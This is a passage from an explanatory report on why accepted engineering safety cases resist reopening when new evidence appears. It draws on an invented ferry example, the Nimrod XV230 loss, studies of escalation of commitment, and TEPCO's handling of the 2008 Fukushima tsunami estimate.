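# Why accepted safety cases are hard to reopen when new evidence appears

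## What a safety case is and what its acceptance settles

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The operator of a nuclear plant, an oil platform or a railway writes one to show that it has identified how people could be harmed and has reduced each risk far enough. Acceptance is the decision by a regulator, or a senior authority inside the company, to rely on the argument and let the activity go ahead. An accident, an inspection or new research may later produce evidence against the case, and in several well-documented instances such evidence took years to change anything.

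Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024, developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have borrowed the term. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature mostly applies it to the moment of release, whereas safety engineers mean a document that they start with the first design and maintain until the system is retired.

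### The parts of a safety case

In an invented example, a company wants to run a small passenger ferry across an estuary, and the harbour authority must accept its safety case before the first sailing. The company's main claim is that the ferry is safe enough to carry up to 60 passengers on this crossing in winds of up to 20 knots. The passenger number, the wind speed and the crossing are the limits of use, and the company makes no claim about the ferry's safety outside them.

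The worst danger is capsize. Water comes in over the door sill if the ferry heels (leans) by 12 degrees, so the company needs a narrower claim to support the main one, that the ferry never heels that far within the limits. Its evidence is a trial in which the builder spread 4,800 kg of sandbags over the deck, took the ferry out in a 20-knot wind and measured a maximum heel of 7 degrees. The argument is that a full load of passengers weighs no more than the sandbags did and sits in much the same places, so the ferry will heel no further with passengers aboard. This argument depends on four assumptions.

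- Passengers with their luggage weigh 80 kg each on average, which makes 4,800 kg for 60 of them.
- They stay spread out over the deck.
- The skipper's wind gauge reads correctly.
- Nobody has altered the ferry since the trial.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the link between evidence and claim a "warrant". The evidence makes the claim probable but does not prove it. A real safety case must make this kind of argument for every listed hazard and give reasons for thinking the list is complete.

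"Safe enough" has a fairly definite meaning in Britain. The operator must keep reducing a risk until the money or effort needed for the next reduction would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Engineers call this principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Under ALARP, the harbour authority would expect the ferry company to fit a higher door sill if it cost a few hundred pounds, but would not expect a new hull.

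### Where the law requires one

In the UK, safety cases were mostly introduced after disasters. Sujan and colleagues link the nuclear rules to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the offshore rules to the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Rail followed in 1994, when privatisation split the network among many companies. In 1996, the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment, and its nuclear regulator, DNSR (2021), requires them for defence nuclear activities. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, list defence, nuclear and rail as sectors where a new system needs a safety case before approval.

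Civil aviation is the exception because, as Sujan and colleagues note, authorities certify aircraft without asking for a safety case. They approve a design by issuing a type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that it meets a long list of set requirements. The manufacturer never has to write the whole argument in one place, but all the parts exist: the claim that the design is fit to fly, the tests and analyses that support it, assumptions (about how pilots react to a failure, for instance), and limits on weight, speed and altitude. Airlines and passengers rely on the certificate much as the harbour authority relies on the ferry company's document, and later evidence can undermine the reasons for it in the same ways. This report therefore treats a type certificate as an accepted safety case for the design.

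Aviation's very low accident rate is awkward for advocates of written safety cases. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but add that this does not show safety cases fail.

### What changes on acceptance

The most obvious effect of accepting a safety case is permission to operate. On a British nuclear site, under the standard conditions reproduced in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a company may not operate a plant that could affect safety until it has put a safety case through its own review. If ONR tells the company it wants to see the case, the company must also wait for ONR's consent. Offshore, nobody may run a production platform until the regulator has accepted the platform's safety case.

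Acceptance can also fix the terms of a safety case. The limits in a nuclear safety case become "operating rules", and ONR approves the ones it most wants to control. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains "approved" as meaning "frozen". Once a rule is approved, the company needs fresh approval to change it, and the wording covers tightening the rule as well as loosening it. According to ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* (2016), EDF Energy, which ran the operating reactors, had to seek approval for every change to an approved rule, however little it mattered for safety, and this made unnecessary work for both the company and ONR.

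Money also makes an accepted case harder to reopen. Nuclear developers seek permission in stages, and ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) sets out the expectation of a satisfactory case before construction, before commissioning and before operation. Each permission lets the developer spend on the next stage, which makes going back more expensive. Timing matters for other reasons too. In an example from Hawkins, the designers of an insulin pump learn from earlier pumps that some patients react to the materials, a hazard missing from their list. Because the pump is still being designed, they add the hazard to the list and write a new claim to cover it. If they learned the same thing after acceptance, patients would already be using the pumps.

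The least visible effect of acceptance is a shift in the burden of proof. Before acceptance, the ferry company has to show that the ferry is safe, and the harbour authority can refuse just because it isn't persuaded. Afterwards, the ferry sails unless somebody produces a reason to stop it. The company still has a legal duty to keep the risk down, so the shift is a practical one, but some rules reflect it. Before accepting a case, an offshore regulator can keep the platform idle simply by withholding its agreement. To have an accepted case revised, it must explain why it believes each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days for the work.

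Companies know this, and it affects what they write. ONR wrote in its guidance that a safety case is mainly meant to help the operator run the plant safely, and secondarily to meet the regulator's needs. When ONR replaced the guidance in June 2026, it said it wanted safety cases to become practical documents that operators use again, rather than papers produced mainly to satisfy a process (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). A document written to win acceptance has served its purpose once it is accepted, and few people have any reason to open it again. Control-room staff who consult a safety case every week are more likely to notice when one of its assumptions has stopped being true.

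### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it holds, invalidates a claim in the safety case or the link between the claim and its evidence. Hawkins, borrowing from the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two kinds.

A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. Suppose that with 55 passengers aboard and a 17-knot wind, both within the limits, the ferry heels 12 degrees and water comes in over the sill. The company had claimed that this could not happen within the limits.

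An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose somebody weighs passengers on the pier for a week and finds that they average 92 kg with luggage. Sixty of them weigh 5,520 kg, which is 720 kg more than the sandbags used in the trial. The ferry may still be stable with that load, but nobody has tested it. Discovering that the builder misread the heel gauge would undercut the whole trial in the same way.

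An undercutting defeater is much easier to ignore once the case has been accepted. Before acceptance, a doubt about the trial hurts the company, which needs the trial to get permission. Two years later, an official who raises the same doubt can show only that something is unknown, while the company can point to two years of safe crossings. That record is evidence, but perhaps weaker than it looks, because the crossings hardly tested the claim if the ferry seldom sailed full in a strong wind.

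Hawkins stresses that defeaters can themselves be challenged. The 12-degree reading may come from a broken gauge and the water from the wash of a passing ship, in which case the claim holds again. A harbour authority that stopped the service on every alarming report would often stop a safe ferry.

### Degrees of reopening

Reopening means treating an accepted safety case as undecided again. There are several steps between ignoring a defeater and withdrawing acceptance. The table lists them, using the ferry as the example, with the matching licence conditions (LC) from ONR's handbook.

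| Step | What happens | The ferry | UK nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on file | The operator records the evidence and the case stands as before | The company files the passenger survey | LC7: record, investigate and report incidents |
| Reassessment | Engineers check whether the argument still holds while operation continues | They recalculate the heel for 5,520 kg | LC15: ONR can direct a review |
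| Interim measure | A temporary restriction, warning or suspension covers the period of the check | The ferry carries at most 52 passengers, who weigh less than the sandbags did | LC31: ONR can direct a shutdown |
| Amendment | The system, the argument or the limits change for good | 52 becomes the permanent limit, or a heavier trial supports 60 | LC23: ONR approves a changed operating rule |
| Withdrawal | Acceptance ends | The ferry stops sailing | LC1: ONR can withdraw a consent or approval |

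A note on file does not by itself reopen a safety case, because nobody has yet questioned the decision. The note is supposed to lead to further action. When a company breaches an operating rule, ONR expects it to investigate the breach and take it into account in the safety cases for that plant and the company's other plants. Reopening a case does not have to change it. Hawkins allows that the argument may be strong enough to withstand the challenge, provided that someone writes down why and someone else reviews the reasoning.

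The table is ordered by severity, but in an emergency the interim measure should come first, within hours, and the study afterwards. Without an interim measure, passengers remain exposed to the risk during the reassessment. Although temporary, an interim measure can also shift the burden of proof. Once ONR has directed a company to shut down a plant, the company cannot restart it without ONR's consent, so the company bears the burden of proof again, as it did before acceptance.

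### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when an accepted safety case stays in force despite new evidence that would have prevented its acceptance if known beforehand. If the harbour authority had seen the passenger survey at the start, it would have refused a limit of 60 passengers and asked for a trial with a heavier load or a lower limit. If the ferry still carries 60 two years after the survey, and the survey has been filed away, the case is locked in.

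A slow decision does not by itself show that an accepted case is too hard to reopen. Suppose that after the 12-degree heel the harbour authority takes four months to decide, and that meanwhile the ferry carries 30 passengers and stays in port when the wind passes 10 knots. Investigators find the broken gauge and the passing ship, and the authority restores the earlier limits. The delay is long, but the evidence, properly understood, would not have stopped acceptance. A quick decision can also be a poor one. The authority might reopen the case within a week, hold one meeting and confirm the limit of 60 on reasoning that it would never have accepted from a new applicant.

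The test is hard to apply because it concerns a decision that nobody made, and hindsight makes it easy to answer yes. The best guide is how the same authority treated comparable applicants, or what criteria it had written down beforehand, but Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors define their acceptance criteria poorly. The comparison must also use the same standard on both sides. If nothing new is known about the ferry and only the rules have become stricter, the authority is instead deciding whether to impose a new requirement on something it has already approved, which nuclear regulators call a backfit. One difference between the two moments may matter. People now use the ferry to get to work and to hospital, so stopping it would take away a service they rely on, which refusing it at the outset would not have done. Lock-in is therefore used here as a descriptive term, and whether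 it is a fault is disputed.

There are four main views on the difficulty of reopening accepted safety cases. One is that acceptance itself biases how people read later evidence, and the standard example is the RAF Nimrod lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Another emphasizes money, reputation and legal risk, which give the people who could reopen a case good reasons to leave it closed. A third is that approvals should be hard to reopen, because operators and the public have to be able to rely on them and many alarms are false. Finally, some engineers blame the way people write safety cases and propose "living" ones, in which the operator monitors the assumptions during use and revises the argument when one fails.

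## The view that acceptance biases how later evidence is read

According to this view, people who have accepted a safety case read new evidence as if the case were true. Its best-known advocates are Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. Both trace the problem to the way safety cases are commissioned. A company asks an engineer to show that a system is safe, so the engineer looks for evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek information that fits an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous information as supporting it.

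In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that designers already believe in their own designs, so a safety engineer adds something only by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a lecture to nuclear engineers. He called the cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argue that the equipment is safe and never ask why a hazard might make it unsafe.

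The ferry shows how this could make a safety case hard to reopen. While writing the case, the engineer has several doubts and records a reason why each one does not matter. Two years after acceptance, a deckhand reports water over the door sill. The manager looks up the trial, sees a maximum heel of 7 degrees under a full load, and concludes that the water must have come from the wash of a passing ship. He files the report and, because the ferry did not capsize, counts the crossing as another safe trip. He is then slightly more confident when the next deckhand reports the same thing. Nobody here is careless or dishonest, and the manager may be right about the passing ship, but he would have reached the same conclusion if he were wrong.

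### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire began where fuel met a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a crossfeed duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The duct ran through the bottom of a bay that also held fuel pipes. The manufacturers fitted it in about 1969. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 they added a permanent air-to-air refuelling system. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ran back into the bay. The next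 most likely source was a leaking coupling, a joint between two fuel pipes.

RAF engineers had seen fuel leaks on the Nimrod since the 1970s. Haddon-Cave says the leaks caused no alarm, and he calls this "the normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined for the way NASA staff got used to warnings before the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986.

New regulations in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's had begun in April 2001, lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that the London Review of Books quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

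According to the review's executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct fire hazard, H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding. The project team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. The project team then went through the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

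Parts of the safety case were plainly false. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several errors. The manual is guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry created after the accident.

| Claim in the safety case | State of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and puts out fires in the bay | The bay had neither detection nor suppression |
| Crews use the duct only to start engines | Hot air passed through it throughout the flight, for the air conditioning |
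| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some ducts had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak figure were right, the aircraft would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce a leak every fortnight. Any mechanic at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, could have corrected the figure, but the writers did not consult the base, and few people there knew the safety case existed.

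Haddon-Cave attributes all this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved thought they were documenting something they already knew.

### How well Nimrod fits

Nimrod fits this view best if the acceptance was the original decision to let the aircraft fly, which came long before anyone wrote a safety case for it. The first Nimrod entered service in 1969. On that reading, the safety case work of 2001 to 2005 was a chance to reopen the decision, with a budget and an independent adviser, but the people doing it treated the question as settled. Hawkins warns that a safety case written after the fact, as paperwork, is especially likely to suffer from confirmation bias.

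The view fits less well when applied to the acceptance of the 2005 safety case, which is the one writers on the subject usually discuss. The history of leaks was available before the sign-off, so this was a bad acceptance from the start, rather than a good one that later evidence failed to overturn. The reasoning in the reports also cannot have misled the people at QinetiQ who signed without reading them.

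The most striking warning also came before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a safety specialist who met Haddon-Cave during his inquiry, the ministry treated such incidents as one-offs and did not consider what this one meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. Nobody seems to have connected the ruptured duct with hazard H73, let alone tried to explain the warning away.

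An earlier warning was dismissed outright, before the Nimrod had a safety case. In July 1998 an RAF review team reported that the Nimrod force was trying to do the same work with fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft, and that this threatened safety. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, quotes notes of a meeting that September in which the team's concerns were called "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Confidence in an aircraft with a long record was evidently enough to produce that reaction.

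The safety case probably made warnings less likely to arise in the 18 months between its completion and the accident. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that the false claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire in the bay. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that a hazard assessment could have identified the fault if it had not contained mistakes. After March 2005, H73 was rated "Tolerable", and anyone worried about the duct would have had to argue against that rating.

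Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases are not "living documents", which points to a mechanism other than confirmation bias. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible only from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester. Mechanics who mended leaks every fortnight therefore had no way to notice that the leaks contradicted it. Confirmation bias does not explain this, because the mechanics would have had to read the safety case and believe it.

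### What the experiments found

Two famous experiments support the psychology behind this view. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at an invented company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All of them then saw either good or bad results for the chosen division over the next five years, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

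When the results were bad, students who had made the original choice gave the failing division $13.07 million on average, while those who had inherited it gave $9.43 million. When the results were good, the averages were $9.18 million and $8.35 million. A struggling division may deserve extra money, but that applies equally to both groups, so it cannot explain why the choosers gave so much more. Staw proposed that they were trying to justify their first decision. Researchers now call this pattern escalation of commitment. It is closely related to the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it.

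Later researchers have not always found this effect. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek ran seven comparisons with 365 people, mostly on marketing decisions, and found little sign of it. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies, Sleesman and colleagues did find that people responsible for the original decision escalate their commitment more. The effect is probably real on average but depends a good deal on the setting.

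The other experiment concerns beliefs rather than money. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine one in each pair. They told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 10 right, regardless of their answers. They then explained that the scores were invented and assigned at random. Participants who had been told 24 still rated their performance and ability higher than those who had been told 10. Observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, made the same mistake about the participants.

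This is close to what happens when an undercutting defeater turns up, because the belief remains after the evidence for it has gone. In the ferry example, the harbour authority would learn that the builder had misread the heel gauge and still feel that the ferry had more or less passed its trial. More encouragingly, when the researchers also explained to participants how discredited beliefs tend to persist, most of the participants' mistaken views of themselves disappeared.

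*Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, pooled data from 6,878 people in experiments on false information and its correction. Corrections worked well, shifting beliefs by more than one standard deviation, but after correction the false information still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. False beliefs persisted more when people had thought up reasons for them. Engineers who write safety cases also think up reasons for a belief, in their case that a system is safe.

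Evidence about safety engineers themselves is scarce. The few studies concern the writing of safety cases, particularly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with the main safety claim at the top and supporting claims and evidence branching out below. Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because the writer starts from the desired answer. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical equipment, also refers to "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation changes the structure of the arguments people produce.

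None of this tests how engineers treat new evidence after acceptance. Researchers could test that directly and fairly simply by describing the same system to two groups of safety engineers, telling one group that the regulator accepted it two years ago and the other that it is awaiting a decision. Both groups would receive the same defeater and recommend what to do. If the first group were more lenient, and the system's safe record or the cost of stopping did not justify this, acceptance itself would be distorting their judgement. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

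### Checks that cannot find a problem

Safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander offer an account that depends less on psychology. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017) describes safety activities that make people more confident but couldn't reveal a problem if there were one. "Probative" means capable of proving something. For any check, it is useful to ask whether the result would have been different if the system had been unsafe.

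The sign-off of the Nimrod reports fails this test. QinetiQ's staff had not read the reports, so they would have signed whatever the reports contained. The signature still signalled to everyone else that an independent adviser was satisfied.

Audits can fail in the same way after acceptance. Suppose an inspector boards the ferry every spring to check that it carries no more than 60 passengers. She can catch an overloaded ferry, but she can't discover that 60 is the wrong limit, because she takes the limit from the accepted safety case. After ten clean inspections everybody trusts the limit more, though nobody has tested it. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors checked companies against the accepted safety case and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

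Even a perfectly rational manager would make this mistake. If he believes an inspection could have found a fault, he is right to become more confident when it finds none, and to want stronger evidence before he changes his mind. He is wrong about what the inspector checks, so a list of the assumptions the inspector does and does not test would help him much more than better training in reasoning.

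### The reply from safety engineers

Peter Ladkin, who researches the safety of computer systems, thinks critics use the term "confirmation bias" far too loosely. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a pair of messages to a mailing list for safety engineers, he defines it more narrowly as believing something, acting and experiencing the world as if it were true, and ending up believing it more for that reason alone. He agrees that people act as if an accepted safety case were true. But if the system really is safe, he says, this is exactly what its developers were trying to achieve, and it makes little sense to call it a bias.

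Another member of the list, Derek Jones, disagreed. He said that turkeys on a farm all expect the farmer to go on feeding them, and that all of them suffer from confirmation bias, including the one that gets a pardon. Ladkin answered that if the farmer likes his turkeys and never means to kill them, their expectation is simply a successful prediction.

Jones has the stronger argument, at least for regulators. A regulator has to judge whether people are reading evidence properly before anyone knows how things will turn out. The ferry's safe record shows how little evidence there may be. Suppose it has made 1,000 crossings, but only five with a full load in a strong wind. Even if it had a one-in-three chance of taking on water on each of those five, it would have a 13% chance of staying dry on all of them. The other 995 crossings make the record look more impressive without showing how the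 ferry handles those conditions.

Ladkin's point about comparison is harder to answer. He takes Leveson to mean that people wrongly conclude a system is safe more often under a safety-case regime than when they tick off specific required measures. He replies that assessors in both kinds of regime work from much the same material, a pile of documents containing arguments and evidence, and perhaps talk to a couple of the people who wrote them. Some companies submit the same material for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors. Any psychological effect should therefore appear in both. This seems right, and it means that abolishing safety cases would not remove the problem. It doesn't weaken the wider claim that accepting a design, by whatever procedure, affects how people read later evidence.

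His evidence that assessors are not biased is weaker. He relies mainly on decades of teaching logic and on working with six to twelve professional assessors, in whom he sees no systematic bias. People are poor judges of bias in colleagues they respect. He also concedes that accepting a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it is a bias that deserves its own name.

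Ladkin believes that badly written rules do more damage. He cites IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which lets companies reuse software on the strength of its past record if they have "adequate documentation". Few people know what counts as adequate, so assessors come under pressure to accept too little and suppliers get refusals they don't understand. He proposes spelling out what the evidence has to look like, whatever the regime.

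Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed much of GSN, blames the way people use safety cases. In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), he described seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which an engineer writes once the design is final and redesign is too expensive. Its typical argument is that something does not quite work as intended but is acceptable because of something else. He also pointed out that writing a safety case and criticising one are separate skills, and that organisations tend to neglect the second.

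On this account, a safety case may start from a claim as long as somebody competent is trying to refute it. A claim and its supporting evidence, set out in order, give a critic something definite to attack. Kelly and Haddon-Cave differ little. Haddon-Cave recommended the article and called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety, and he adopted advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that writers should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Leveson disagrees more, doubting that an outside critic can make up for a writer who is looking for the wrong thing.

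### From the laboratory to organisations

Most participants in such experiments act alone, know little about the subject and have nothing at stake. Staw later looked for escalation in real companies. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), he, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. This matches the laboratory finding that students who had inherited a decision were more willing to cut its funding. The bank evidence is not conclusive, because new managers also like to take losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

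If escalation works the same way in safety, organisations should give the job of reopening a case to people who neither wrote nor accepted it. Belief perseverance is harder to correct by changing the staff, because the observers in the suicide-note experiment kept the false belief even though they had made no decision to justify. The Nimrod case looks more like belief perseverance. Staff at three organisations shared the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", and the design decisions they trusted were up to 30 years old.

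It is also reasonable to keep a well-supported belief, and an engineer who trusts thirty years of flying over one doubtful report may be reasoning correctly. But the Nimrod's record included fuel leaks, and anyone who counted the years without a fatal fire should also have counted the leaks that happened not to catch fire.

We cannot tell from the Nimrod case how much bias contributed, because the people involved were also overworked and distracted. The ministry had set its logistics organisation a 20% cost-cutting target, and Haddon-Cave found that Baber and his colleague Wing Commander Michael Eagles gave the safety case less attention than it needed because they were busy cutting costs and reorganising. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that budgets had replaced airworthiness by 2004 as the subject ambitious officers needed to master.

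## The view that money, reputation and legal risk keep cases closed

Managers may also read new evidence correctly but leave the case closed because reopening it would cost them too much. In the ferry example, suppose the manager accepts the passenger survey and agrees that a full load is heavier than the sandbags were. Cutting the limit to 52 would lose the company £24,000 a year in fares. Suppose also that the heavier load gives the ferry a one in a thousand chance of capsizing each year, and that a capsize would do £50 million of harm. Keeping the limit at 60 then does an average of £50,000 of harm a year, which is more than the lost fares, so the lower limit is worthwhile overall. But the company is worth only £500,000 and, leaving insurance aside, cannot lose more than that, so its own average loss is only £500 a year. A manager who thinks only of the company therefore keeps the limit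 at 60.

The best-known official account of this kind concerns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors and the evacuation of about 150,000 people. Japan's parliament set up a commission to investigate. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), called the accident "manmade" and blamed organisations that put their own interests before public safety. Four concerns come up in the report: repairs and lost output, the embarrassment of admitting an earlier error, the regulator's own exposure, and legal liability.

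### The 2008 tsunami estimate

Japan did not ask the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, for a safety case in the British sense, but it approved the plant on the same kind of argument, including a claim that no tsunami would rise higher than the plant could withstand. In 2008 TEPCO put the maximum tsunami height at 5.4 to 5.7 metres, using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002. The method assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would happen off Fukushima. Five months after the method was published, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded in its "long-term evaluation" that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. This undercut TEPCO's claim but did not show how high a wave might be.

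Okuyama (2026) used trial records in *TEPCO and its governance* to trace what TEPCO did next. In 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their existing plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to adopt the long-term evaluation for this check. In spring 2008 a contractor used the evaluation to calculate a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and engineers in the department knew that a wave that stayed above that level would knock out the plant's power and therefore its cooling.

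TEPCO's civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the evaluation, and to keep the old design height until the society reported. Makoto Takao, a manager in the civil engineering group, testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Toshimichi Kaneto, a colleague, was fairly sure the study would still find that a larger tsunami was possible, and expected TEPCO to build some defence eventually.

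A year later the civil engineers proposed a single body to link the work of the separate groups within their department. When Sakai raised the proposal with the manager of another group, the manager asked whether Sakai could really go to the plant's busy manufacturers with a tsunami height that was still undetermined. It was undetermined because TEPCO had sent the question out for study. TEPCO had taken no effective measures when the tsunami arrived, 31 months after Muto's decision, and flooded the site to about 14 metres.

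Asking experts to check a surprising estimate is reasonable, and the Society's own method gave a much lower figure. But TEPCO took no interim measures during the study, so the plant relied on the disputed claim throughout.

### Repairs and lost output

A company pays for a repair at once, but the accident it would prevent will probably never happen, and almost certainly not while the present managers are in their jobs. The tsunami calculations Muto had in 2008 put a wave above 10 metres at once in tens of thousands of years. Even at once in 10,000 years, a manager who serves for three years has a 0.03% chance of seeing it. If he orders a seawall, he has to find the money now, and if he stops the reactors during the work, he loses their output too. Waiting can make a repair cheaper, which is one reason companies save repairs for the next planned update, as Boeing did with a faulty cockpit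 alert on the 737 MAX. Regulators also consider cost, and the US backfit rule generally obliges the nuclear regulator to justify the expense of a new requirement.

NAIIC found many signs that money mattered at TEPCO. At its central meetings on nuclear risk, the company discussed the loss of public trust and lower operating rates but never listed a severe accident as a risk. TEPCO explained this omission by saying that its on-site plant department dealt with safety. It also postponed its own deadline for the full earthquake check from June 2009 to January 2016. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the department that oversaw the civil engineers, told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the 15.7 metre figure and thought it unrealistic to build defences against such a wave.

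However, the cost of protection explains less than one might expect. Between December 2008 and September 2009, the Japan Atomic Power Company, in which TEPCO held shares, waterproofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant for 33 million yen (about $350,000). Okuyama estimates that such measures cost from tens of millions to billions of yen. A document for a February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's president also listed better waterproofing among the options.

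In 2022 a court put TEPCO's loss from the accident at 13 trillion yen. If a loss of that size comes once in 50,000 years, it averages 260 million yen a year. At the Tokai Daini price, waterproofing would have paid for itself in under two months, and at 2 billion yen it would have taken about eight years. This assumes that the doors would have held, which is uncertain. Even so, a company that believed its engineers' figures and cared only about money should have bought the doors. TEPCO's managers either did not believe the figures or were worried about something other than money.

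### Admitting an earlier error

Waterproof doors are cheap to fit, but a company can turn down even a small repair like this because of the larger questions it raises. If a plant needs protection from a 15-metre wave, people will ask why it ran without that protection before and whether it should keep running. The stronger the original assurance, the more damaging these questions become. According to NAIIC, the operators and regulators had insisted so loudly that safety was "guaranteed" that both had an interest in avoiding any finding that threatened the running of existing reactors.

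This differs from the sunk-cost experiments, in which students who had chosen a failing division seemed to be justifying the choice to themselves. Here a manager may know that the first decision was wrong and fear only what others will do when they find out.

The clearest evidence for this motive comes from after the accident. In June 2012 TEPCO reported that its staff had never imagined such a tsunami and could not have. Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer at the company, thought the report showed far too little remorse and began work on a franker account. According to a former government official whom Okuyama interviewed, the corporate affairs and planning departments fiercely opposed him, because admitting that the accident was partly man-made would "sell out" former executives who might end up in court. TEPCO published Anegawa's account in March 2013 but continued to tell courts that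 its precautions had been appropriate.

On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, TEPCO engineers met officials who were preparing a new edition of the long-term evaluation. The new edition had a passage about huge tsunamis that had struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima, and TEPCO asked the officials to change wording that could suggest these had happened repeatedly. A draft dated 8 March said there was too little data to tell whether they had. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to be accurate, and a company may reasonably comment on a draft. But a NISA examiner had already told Takao that NISA might issue instructions to the operators, depending on what the new edition contained, and Muto had warned that the impact could be huge.

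### The regulator's own exposure

A regulator that reopens a safety case has to explain why it accepted the case. If its reasoning was faulty, every other approval based on that reasoning comes into question. NISA had accepted the Society of Civil Engineers' method as a standard without examining whether it was valid, so rejecting the method at Fukushima would have cast doubt on other plants. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

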